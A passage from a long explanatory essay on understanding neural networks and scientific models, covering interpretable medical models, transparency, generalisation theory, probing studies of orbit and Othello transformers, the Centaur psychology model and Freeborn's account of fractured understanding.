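where S is the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre), α the fraction that the Earth reflects (about 0.3), σ a physical constant and T the temperature. This gives 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, although the actual average at the surface is about 15 °C. The next model up might add a layer of air that lets sunlight through but absorbs all the heat rising from the ground. The layer sends half of that heat back down, so the ground has to radiate twice as much as before, which multiplies its temperature by the fourth root of 2. The result is 303 kelvin, or 30 °C. Neither figure is accurate, but it is obvious what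 the layer of air does and why.

More elaborate models in the hierarchy might simulate winds on a planet without water, or on one covered by ocean. If a detailed model shows the jet stream moving towards the pole as the climate warms, researchers can check whether warming moves it in the dry model too. If it does, rain and clouds are not necessary for such a shift. However, the jet stream could move for different reasons in the two models, so researchers also have to check whether the mechanism they found in the dry model also operates in the detailed one.

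In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division of labour. They think large black-box models can help neuroscientists analyse data, form hypotheses and train more understandable models. But they want scientists to keep using understandable models to explain the brain, even when a black box predicts more accurately.

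### Knowing where a model will fail

Even people who care only about prediction have reasons to want a model they can understand. Park and colleagues point out that interpretable models let scientists say how an intervention would change a result and where a model fails. In Rudin's work on manholes, for example, the power company's engineers could follow the logistic regression, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data and define the problem better. This work made the predictions more accurate, whereas switching to a more complex method had not.

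In the 1990s, researchers in the United States tried several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one data set, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

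Another method produced readable rules from the same data, including the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The neural network had presumably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could see it there or tell what similar patterns the network contained. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients.

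Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used a generalised additive model with extra terms for some pairs of features, and people can inspect these terms as coloured charts. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly higher than a random forest's on the same data, so the readable model was no less accurate here. The model also associated asthma with lower risk, and this time the doctors could see the pattern and ask where it came from.

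Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward but only 6 per cent in intensive care, and that 11 per cent of other patients would die on the ward. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and all the others go to the ward, the records will show death rates of 6 and 11 per cent, and a model that predicts these rates will be accurate.

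But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how likely patients are to die without intensive treatment. A hospital that relied on the model would send home people with asthma because their predicted risk was only 6 per cent, and so deprive them of the care that had kept their risk that low. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the danger, because the people with asthma in those records had received intensive care too.

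To discover the mistake, somebody had to read the model and also know how asthma affects pneumonia and how hospitals treat people who have both. People might have missed a strange pattern involving a less familiar condition, even in a model that everyone could read.

Because the model adds up separate terms, doctors can remove the asthma term, or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without rebuilding the rest. The corrected model would be safer, but it would probably score slightly worse on the old records, because the asthma patients in those records survived more often.

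## Which parts of a neural network are understood

Understanding a neural network can mean understanding its architecture, its training rule, its individual weights, its trained function, or why training produces a function that works on new data. Researchers understand some of these much better than others, so the common remark that nobody understands neural networks is too sweeping. The researchers who thought their pneumonia network too risky to use, for example, had chosen its layers, knew the rule that adjusted its weights, and could have printed out every weight. But they could not say what it would predict for an unusual patient, or why.

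### What a network is a model of

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes three senses in which people call neural networks models. A network can be a crude model of a brain, with units in place of neurons. A learning algorithm can be an abstract model of an aspect of human learning, such as forming a general concept from many examples. And a trained function can be a model of patterns in its data. The shipyard's network is a model of how resistance varies among hulls, and nobody offers it as a model of a brain. Real neurons are far more complicated than its units, and brains probably don't learn by gradient descent, but neither fact is evidence against its estimates.

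Boge points out that engineers can use such a network without giving its inner parts any meaning. Every symbol in the stunt planner's formula stands for something, such as the length of the bridge or the angle of its leaves, but in the shipyard's network only the four measurements and the final estimate stand for anything.

Philosophers dispute whether those inner parts represent anything. The dispute is confusing because people use "representation" in two ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that in machine learning, a representation is an internal encoding of data that a network can use to perform some operation. Every hidden layer produces representations in this sense. Philosophers of science usually use the word to mean a relation between a model and its target.

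Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that trained networks represent their targets in the philosophers' sense, because their inputs and outputs stand for features of those targets. But he sees no good reason to believe that individual units or weights stand for anything, so he classes networks as highly idealised models. He compares them with a lattice gas, which physicists have used to model flowing liquids and gases on a two-dimensional grid in discrete time steps. A lattice gas can reproduce the large-scale pattern of a flow, but a physicist would be wrong to take its grid for part of a real fluid.

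One of Duede's examples is a 2018 study of a network that predicts how much energy a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements. The network's first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede replies that they had already assumed the layers represent chemistry, when the layers might only be transforming the inputs in a useful way. He also argues that a unit's contribution changes too easily to have a definite meaning, since adding one training example or repeating the training alters what every unit contributes.

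The argument from retraining seems hasty, because a retrained network could encode the same thing in different units. Researchers also now have better evidence than a pattern in a layer. They made GraphCast predict a stronger hurricane by strengthening a feature that was active around cyclones, so the feature affects the forecast as its supposed meaning would suggest.

Even then, it is hard to say exactly what the feature represents. Landau and Keren cite a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A certain brain state might occur when someone sees a dog and also when she sees a horse in bad light. Correlation alone doesn't show whether the state represents dogs, in which case she has mistaken the horse for a dog, or dogs and badly lit horses, in which case she has made no mistake. GraphCast's feature might similarly represent cyclones or any tight, rotating area of low pressure. Landau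 and Keren think the answer depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state, which researchers can find out only by studying the network's inner workings.

Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, accepts that networks are not very similar to their targets, but compares them with toy models, which can teach scientists something despite the same lack of similarity. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, answers that scientists learn from a toy model by interpreting its parts, whereas they usually only read off a network's result. An ecologist who uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, for example, knows that the parameter m is the predators' death rate. Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers build knowledge of the target into the architecture. AlphaFold2, a later version of DeepMind's protein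 network, includes operations that constrain its estimates of the distances between amino acids, since the distance from A to C should not exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Biologists know what that part of the architecture is for, even if they cannot interpret the weights.

Scientists need to settle such questions before they can learn about proteins from a network's inner parts. But they can try to understand the network itself without settling them, just as a student can understand a model of an imaginary population.

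### Two networks

The following network represents nothing in particular. It has one input, two hidden units and one output:

output = relu(x) + relu(−x)

If x is 3, the units give 3 and 0. If x is −3, they give 0 and 3. For any x, one unit outputs zero and the other outputs the size of x, so the network, which adds the two outputs, returns the absolute value of x. Anyone who sees this can also work out how changing the network would affect its output. Subtracting the second unit's output instead of adding it gives relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. Giving both hidden units a bias of −1 makes the network return zero for x between −1 and 1, and the absolute value of x minus 1 everywhere else.

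Beginners in machine learning often build a network that reads handwritten digits. Each image is a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel. A typical version has 128 hidden units and ten outputs, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest output. Every hidden unit has a weight for each pixel and a bias, and every output has a weight for each hidden unit and a bias:

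hidden layer: 784 × 128 + 128 = 100,480

output layer: 128 × 10 + 10 = 1,290

The network has 101,770 parameters, which would fill about 200 pages at 500 numbers to a page. Calculating its answer for one image by hand would take 101,632 multiplications, or about seven working weeks at ten seconds each. A person who did this would know that the network's answer was 7, but not what it would answer if the writer had put a bar through the stem.

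The absolute-value network is easier to understand partly because it has so few cases. For any nonzero x, exactly one unit is active, so a person only has to consider positive and negative numbers separately, and in each case the network is just a weighted sum. The digit classifier also reduces to a weighted sum once we know which hidden units are active, but its 128 hidden units can each be active or inactive, which allows up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Nobody can go through them all, and nobody has found a short description that covers them.

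People can often guess the classifier's answer even without seeing its weights, because they can read digits and know that the network is accurate. If they see a clear 7, they will guess that the network will answer 7, and they will usually be right. They would do much worse if asked about a smudge that could be a 4 or a 9, or about the effect of doubling the weights of the fortieth hidden unit.

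Individual weights also mean little by themselves, because many different sets of weights give the same function. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, since relu(2x)/2 equals relu(x). Reordering the digit classifier's hidden units, along with their weights, also leaves it unchanged, and there are more than 10²¹⁵ possible orders. The function depends on how the weights combine, so someone can know every weight exactly without understanding the network.

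### Three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge people can have about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular execution, including what the hardware did and what data went in.

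A person can have one kind of transparency without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew exactly which model they wanted to calculate but lacked structural transparency. They used two standard software packages, and when they compared the results, they found coding errors that other users had missed. Climate models can lack functional transparency because programmers add local patches that make the program work but have no basis in theory, and eventually the program no longer follows the algorithm its developers had in mind. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

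Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one that results from it. People who build a digit classifier know the learning algorithm well. They can also see in the code how each unit of the trained network works, and they can record every number it produces on a run. But they don't know what rules the trained network uses to tell a 4 from a 9, so they lack functional transparency. Creel points out that they could trace an image through every unit and correctly predict the network's answer without knowing why the network got it right or how much each unit contributed. Duede thinks that such networks also lack structural transparency, because nobody can say how the weights realise the high-level rules.

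The absolute-value network is transparent in all three ways. Its rule is to return the absolute value of x. Two units implement this rule, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and a run can be worked out in two lines of arithmetic.

### Architecture and training

Researchers know most about the things they choose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists these as the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. It argues that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since anyone can write down the equation for each step and measure every weight along the way, and that the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the process.

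Knowledge of the architecture can answer some questions that would otherwise need an experiment. Suppose somebody scrambled the pixels of every digit image in the same way, so that people could no longer read them. A new classifier trained on the scrambled images would learn just as well on average. This is because each hidden unit receives all 784 pixels, and nothing in the architecture or the random starting weights depends on which pixels are neighbours. Many networks for photographs would learn less well from scrambled images, because their units take input from small patches of the image.

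Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

The training rule itself fits on one line:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

Gradient descent updates each weight by subtracting the learning rate times the slope of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. In simple cases, researchers can work out everything this rule will do. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w and should learn to return the input unchanged, which requires w = 1. With an input of 1, the loss is (w − 1)² and its slope is 2(w − 1). At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, so a weight that starts at zero reaches about 0.89 after ten steps.

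If the model has two weights in a row, a and b, it multiplies the input by ab, and the slope for each weight now depends on the other:

slope for a = 2(ab − 1)b

When both weights start at 0.01, these slopes are tiny and ab barely changes at first. After 10 steps ab is still below 0.01, after 20 it is about 0.13, and after 30 it is about 0.92. The growth starts slowly because each weight's slope is small while the other weight is small. A person watching only the loss might think instead that the model had suddenly discovered something.

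This is a very small deep linear network, which is a network without activation functions. Simon and colleagues count such solvable cases among five signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging. Another sign is that simple empirical laws describe overall quantities in large networks, such as their error on test data. Engineers use these laws to decide how to allocate computing power, and they can carry some training settings over from small networks to large ones. But Simon and colleagues admit that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error, and that no unified account explains why networks perform as well as they do. They also hope mainly to predict coarse averages, as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. Such a theory could predict these averages very well without explaining how a given network recognizes a 4.

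### Why networks work on new data

The hardest part of such a theory may be generalisation, that is, good performance on data that the network did not train on. Suppose an engineer trains a network with five hidden units to return the absolute value of x, using only x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The function relu(x) + relu(−x) fits all five points perfectly, but so does

relu(x) + relu(−x) + 40·relu(x − 1.25) − 80·relu(x − 1.5) + 40·relu(x − 1.75)

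The last three terms cancel except between 1.25 and 1.75, where they make a spike. At x = 1.5 this second network returns 11.5 instead of 1.5. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so if training tends to avoid the spike, something other than the fit must explain why.

Classical learning theory appeals to the limited capacity of the architecture, roughly the variety of functions it can compute. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) gives the typical form of its results:

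error on new data ≤ error on training data + capacity / number of examples

If the architecture can compute only a few functions, a function that fits many examples is unlikely to fit them by luck. But modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and the last term of the formula can then exceed 100 per cent, in which case the formula guarantees nothing.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that ordinary deep networks can fit randomly assigned labels. If images of digits are labelled at random, a large enough network can memorise the labels, but it will get about 90 per cent of new ones wrong because the labels are unrelated to the images. With the true labels, the same architecture can also reach a perfect training score and then do well on new images. So the architecture and the training score, even together, cannot explain why the network succeeds.

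Many researchers think that training tends to produce simple functions, and they have looked for the cause in gradient descent. For example, they have shown that in some settings it leads to solutions with small weights. But networks also generalise when trained with many other methods, which suggests that gradient descent is not the whole explanation.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers what would happen without such a preference if weights were picked at random from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data to a chosen precision. The five-unit network shows why a random choice might still give the plain absolute value. Two units are enough to compute that function. The other three can have any outgoing weights if their biases are low enough that they output zero for every x in the range. The spike needs all five units, and their weights have to match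 closely for the network to fit the point at x = 2. Far more settings therefore give the plain function than the spike, so a random choice is more likely to produce it.

Madhow and Wang prove a general result of this kind. Suppose a small network, of width w and depth d, could account for the data. Then the chance that a randomly chosen large network, of width W and depth D, misses the right answer for a new input by more than the chosen precision is, with high probability, no more than roughly

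w · d · W · D / n

where n is the number of training examples. This leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the risk grows and is not meant for calculating an actual error rate. Doubling the width of a deep network roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this figure. They also extend the result to data in which some of the labels are wrong.

Nobody could carry out this procedure on a network of realistic size, as Madhow and Wang acknowledge, and gradient descent does not select networks at random. The theorem also assumes that a fairly small network could perform the task, which may be false for language or photographs. Still, the theorem makes it plausible that part of the explanation lies in the architecture rather than the training rule, though it does not complete the explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning,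 lists as an open problem how to develop theories of generalisation that account for what a network has learned, instead of treating it as an arbitrary member of a large class.

### Understanding the recipe instead

If researchers understand how networks are made much better than how the finished networks work, perhaps they should try to understand networks through how they are made. In fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) conclude that such networks are dramatically easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their connections or the responses of their units. They suspect that neuroscientists may likewise find the rules of development and learning easier to understand than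 the resulting brain. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, a review co-written by Kording, names three components that designers specify: the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, which the loss function measures.

These components explain why scrambling the pixels makes no difference to the digit classifier, and why a model with two weights in a row learns slowly at first. Such explanations apply to every network made in the same way, whereas a discovery about a particular hidden unit in one network may not apply to any other network.

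However, the three components do not determine what a particular trained network does. If somebody swapped the labels "3" and "8" in the training data, the same code would produce a classifier that called 3s 8s. The weights at the start of training matter too. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a 2021 finding by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen that changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth can have as much effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh. Two networks whose starting weights differ may have similar error rates and still classify particular images differently.

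If Lillicrap and Kording added the data and the starting weights to the recipe, it would determine the trained network, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. But for a network of any substantial size, the only known way to get from the full recipe to the network's behaviour is to run the training. This objection doesn't refute their comparative claim, since the recipe may well be easier to understand than the trained function, but the two are different things.

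Suppose two hospitals use the same code to train networks on their pneumonia records. The first has always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, while the second has treated them on ordinary wards. The first hospital's network will probably associate asthma with a lower risk of death, and the second's with a higher risk. A doctor who understood all the code but knew nothing about the records could not tell which hospital's network was which.

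## What accurate prediction shows about a network's internal structure

The absolute-value network in the previous section adds the outputs of two hidden units. Another network could do the same job with one hidden unit and a direct connection from input to output:

first network = relu(x) + relu(−x)

second network = 2·relu(x) − x

If x is 3, the second network returns 6 − 3 = 3. If x is −3, it returns 0 + 3 = 3. The two networks return the same output for every number, so nobody could tell them apart by testing their outputs.

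They differ in how they respond to changes. Suppose an engineer retrains both on one new example, in which the right answer for 2 is 4, and lets gradient descent adjust only the weights in the final sum. In the first network, the second unit outputs zero when x is 2, so only the weight on relu(x) changes, from 1 to 2. In the second network, relu(x) and x are both 2, so gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount:

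first network = 2·relu(x) + relu(−x)

second network = 2.5·relu(x) − 0.5x

Both networks now double positive numbers. But if x is −2, the first still returns 2, while the second returns 1.

Accuracy can still be evidence about what is inside a network. Its strength depends on how likely a network without the structure in question would be to score as well:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the score with the structure / chance without it)

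Accurate prediction can be strong evidence that a network has captured a general rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a network that learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Freeborn trained it on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. A network that had only stored those answers would have to guess the rest, and would be right about once in 113 tries. After long training the network got nearly all of the remaining pairs right, so it had very probably captured some general rule. A high score is much weaker evidence for a particular structure when several different structures would produce it.

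### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets well because he had worked out that they move in ellipses, with the Sun at one focus. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

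They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When predicting one step ahead, the network had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet had not moved.

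To find out what produced this accuracy, Vafa and colleagues retrained the network on small amounts of new data and tested how it generalised, much as the engineer did with the two absolute-value networks. They gave it the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points on our solar system's orbits and retrained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. A simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases, predicted the forces well.

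They then retrained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and had a program search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three did not mention distance at all, including this one, where F is the force and m₁ the mass of one of the two bodies:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

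The program found Newton's law every time it was given the comparison method's predictions. The five odd formulas are therefore good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow that law. They are probably not five laws stored in the network, because the program has to return a short formula even when the predictions don't follow one.

A small planet's mass cancels out of its orbit, as in the formula for the Moon, so no network could work out the mass from the path. The test on our own solar system was still fair, because the researchers had rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and it did no better.

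Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were badly wrong. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training text of all three, but the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Newer models have replaced all three, so the result may not hold today.

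### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval like a separate word. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training, the best linear prediction of position from the network's internal values had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this roughly can hardly calculate distances, or the inverse-square force that depends on them.

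Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many earlier positions the transformers could use. Then they used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and the dimensions of its elliptical orbit in the transformers' internal values. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those values, fitted after training to estimate a quantity.

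| Earlier positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

A standard approximation for short time steps shows why a network with only two positions would need something like the force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

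The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that calculates the next position from the acceleration has to calculate the force, or something proportional to it. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse to many points also evens out the noise, which is how Liu and colleagues explain the lower error.

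In this comparison, the more accurate network represented the force less well, so a low prediction error would count slightly against Newton's law being represented in the network. The more accurate network still captured something real, because planets do move in ellipses. An orbit has a shape as well as a cause, so asking whether a network has captured "the" structure of its target wrongly assumes that there is only one.

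The difference should matter outside the training data. If another star passed close by, the planet's path would stop being an ellipse, and a network that relied on ellipses would predict the path incorrectly. Liu and colleagues expect networks that compute forces to predict better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation. Their test was easier than the earlier one because every sun in their data had the same mass. A probe can only find what researchers already know to look for, and they knew to look for ellipses because of Kepler.

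### Networks that contain the state of a game

Researchers can sometimes read a quantity off a network's internal values even though the network does not use it. To test whether it does, they can change those values and see whether the output changes to match, as they did with GraphCast's cyclone feature. The best-known example involves Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line.

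Freeborn describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second, small network could identify the contents of each square from the transformer's internal values with an error rate of about 2 per cent. When the researchers altered those values to represent a different disc on a square, the transformer's predicted moves shifted to those that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game, which the transformer could not have memorised.

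Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks. Over 99 per cent of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal. The researchers then assigned arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, to board positions and retrained each network on 100 labelled examples. If a network organised what it learned around the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than one never trained on Othello. The trained transformer also tended to give the same label to different positions that allowed the same next moves.

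Predicting legal moves may not require knowing the whole board. A network retrained to reconstruct positions often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Training a network only to predict moves doesn't reward it for distinguishing positions that allow the same moves.

But learning the moves did teach the transformer something about the board. In another test, Vafa and colleagues retrained it to predict which player had more discs, and it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer that started from random weights. So the two sets of experiments are compatible, because a network can represent much of the board and use it to choose moves without relying on it for everything it learns later.

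Video games give clearer evidence of matching structure. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) studied two networks with very different designs that simulate the arcade games Breakout and Pong by predicting what will appear on the screen. Linear probes could read the state of the game from both networks almost as well as more flexible probes, with a gap of at most 0.06. Changing the internal values changed the networks' predictions in close proportion (r > 0.95). Accuracy and structure probably go together here because of the task. A network that failed to track the ball in Pong would draw it in the wrong place, which would immediately lower its accuracy.

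### Two ways to draw a skull

Even perfect accuracy on every possible input doesn't show how a network produces its outputs. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it at every point produces an image. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where, over many generations, visitors chose the pictures they liked and a program varied the networks that drew them. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to reproduce these pictures, including one of a skull.

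The two skulls looked almost identical, but the networks that produced them were organised differently. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close an eye without altering the rest of the face. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to any part of a face.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because information about one thing is split among separate pieces, and entangled, because those pieces affect other things that ought to be independent. The second absolute-value network has a mild form of the same problem, since retraining it on a positive number spoiled its answers for negative ones. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent for all the observed data and still predict different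 results when someone intervenes to change something.

A few pictures cannot establish the hypothesis that ordinary training tends to produce this kind of organisation in large networks as well as small ones. It is also debatable whether a picture has a correct internal organisation that a network could fail to learn. An opening mouth seems natural to people who know that jaws move, but the trained network had only one still image to learn from. Visitors to Picbreeder chose among many variations, which may have favoured networks that varied in ways people find meaningful. The comparison does show that a network can reproduce a whole picture correctly even when its parts correspond to nothing that people recognise in the picture.

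### Centaur and the human mind

Psychologists disagree in a similar way about a model called Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

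Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur captures something about human cognition. A single model is unlikely to predict behaviour in so many different tasks without reflecting something they have in common. They also found that Centaur's internal values predicted people's brain activity better than those of the original Llama.

Jeffrey Bowers and other critics reply that Centaur behaves in ways no human mind could. In a short-term memory test, it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer, and found that Centaur still often predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. The model may have relied on patterns in the earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat them, without using the description of the task.

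Centaur's defenders could say that a model of people's choices need not share their memory limits, just as the shipbuilder's small hull need not be made of steel. That is a good defence of Centaur as a predictor, but it doesn't support the claim that Centaur works like a human mind. People forget digits because of how their memory is organised, so a model with the same organisation should forget them too. Centaur's accuracy is better evidence of how predictable people's choices are than of how closely Centaur resembles a mind.

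Psychologists can use Centaur's predictions to see how much a simpler theory leaves out and to improve that theory, whether or not Centaur resembles a mind. Binz and colleagues did this for one experiment on decisions. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and an understandable model missed, then used those choices to improve the understandable model until it predicted about as well as Centaur.

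### When a network itself understands its target

Freeborn thinks that, under certain conditions, a network that contains a particular structure also understands its target. This claim is about how the network relates to the world, and it is separate from whether any person understands the network.

On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of a target if it meets four conditions. It must contain an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target. The model must track the property without simply memorising cases. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, must connect parts of the model to parts of the target. The system must also be able to use the model to work out the property, at least approximately. In the Othello network, for example, the model is the internal representation of the board, and one bridge principle is the convention that ties each symbol in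 a list of moves to a square. Without such conventions, the network's numbers would not be about Othello, so Freeborn usually attributes understanding to the whole working system and not to the weights alone.

He also suggests a test for memorisation. Researchers change something that should make no difference, such as the lighting in a photograph, and check whether the prediction stays the same. A system that depends on accidental details of its training examples will tend to fail.

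Freeborn calls this account thin because it doesn't require consciousness, language, or a grasp of causes. Under this account, understanding comes in degrees and can cover one property but not another. Vafa and colleagues' transformer could therefore understand where planets will be without understanding the forces on them. Freeborn also thinks that Newton understood the orbits better than Kepler, and that Kepler understood them better than the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who had recorded the planets' positions accurately but had no simple model behind them.

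Freeborn tried the first of these steps with networks trained on Brahe's observations of Mars. One version fitted curves to the planet's direction in the sky on each date. It matched the observations and filled the gaps between them, but it contained no orbit. The other version assumed that Mars moves in an ellipse around the Sun, and training had to find which ellipse. Training gave an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093. However, Freeborn had built in the ellipse, and he admits that it is debatable how much of the resulting understanding belongs to the network.

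Freeborn agrees that neural networks fit curves, but argues that a fitted curve can track a real pattern. The common objection that networks only fit curves therefore doesn't show that they cannot understand anything. He trained a small network on points in and around a ring-shaped surface, giving it only a number for each point. The network learned a surface made of many flat patches that joined into a single ring with one hole, although the training data included no labels for holes.

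A stronger objection is that the account makes understanding too easy to achieve. A system that relies on many narrow rules of thumb meets the conditions to some degree, as long as each rule tracks a real pattern. Freeborn accepts this, and much of his paper is about how such understanding falls short.

### Why Freeborn calls it fractured

Freeborn compares networks with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few explicit principles account for many different cases. Newton's laws come close to this ideal, but networks usually don't. Freeborn calls their understanding fractured because it tends to consist of many pieces that each work in a limited range.

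Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they studied did arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb, each of which applied to some numbers, rather than by memorising sums or following general rules. Even where a network has a more unified model, its internal quantities may not be the ones people would choose. The Othello network represents discs most simply as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas researchers had first looked for a distinction between black and white.

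Freeborn draws on the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who holds that in a unified theory, evidence for one part also supports the others. For example, an accurate prediction of Mars's orbit supports Newton's law of gravitation, and so gives some reason to trust the law's predictions about a comet. In a patchwork, success in one region is little evidence of success in another. A high average score on held-out data may therefore be a poor guide to a network's performance on inputs unlike most of that data.

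Freeborn gives three reasons why patchworks are common. A large network can represent a great many of them. Gradient descent improves the fit in small steps, so it may reach a patchwork before it reaches anything more unified. Once a patchwork fits the training data well, further changes can reduce the loss only slightly. The network that learned remainders got its training examples almost perfectly right long before it could handle new pairs. It later learned a general rule because the training method also penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions. According to Freeborn, such a network would have gone on memorising without that penalty.

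He does not think fractured understanding is unique to machines. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon. But people can, at least sometimes, write down the equations and work out how the ball would fall there.

People and networks can each understand something that the other does not. A programmer can completely understand a program that looks up stored answers, although by Freeborn's account the program itself understands nothing. Conversely, if Freeborn is right, the Othello network understood the state of the game before Li and colleagues used probes to look inside it, when nobody knew that it represented a board.

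## Recovering the algorithm inside a network

Li and colleagues showed that the Othello network represented the board and used this representation to choose moves, but they did not show how it computed which moves were legal. Research in mechanistic interpretability tries to answer such questions by studying a trained network's internal parts to recover the algorithm it carries out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires explanations in this field to describe causes inside the network and to be falsifiable. The aim is to understand the network itself, whether or not it predicts anything in the world.

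### Addition on a clock face

The best-known success is reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a single-layer transformer to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, a task that Freeborn's network also learned. After training on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, the transformer answered nearly all the others correctly, and the researchers worked out from its weights how it did so.

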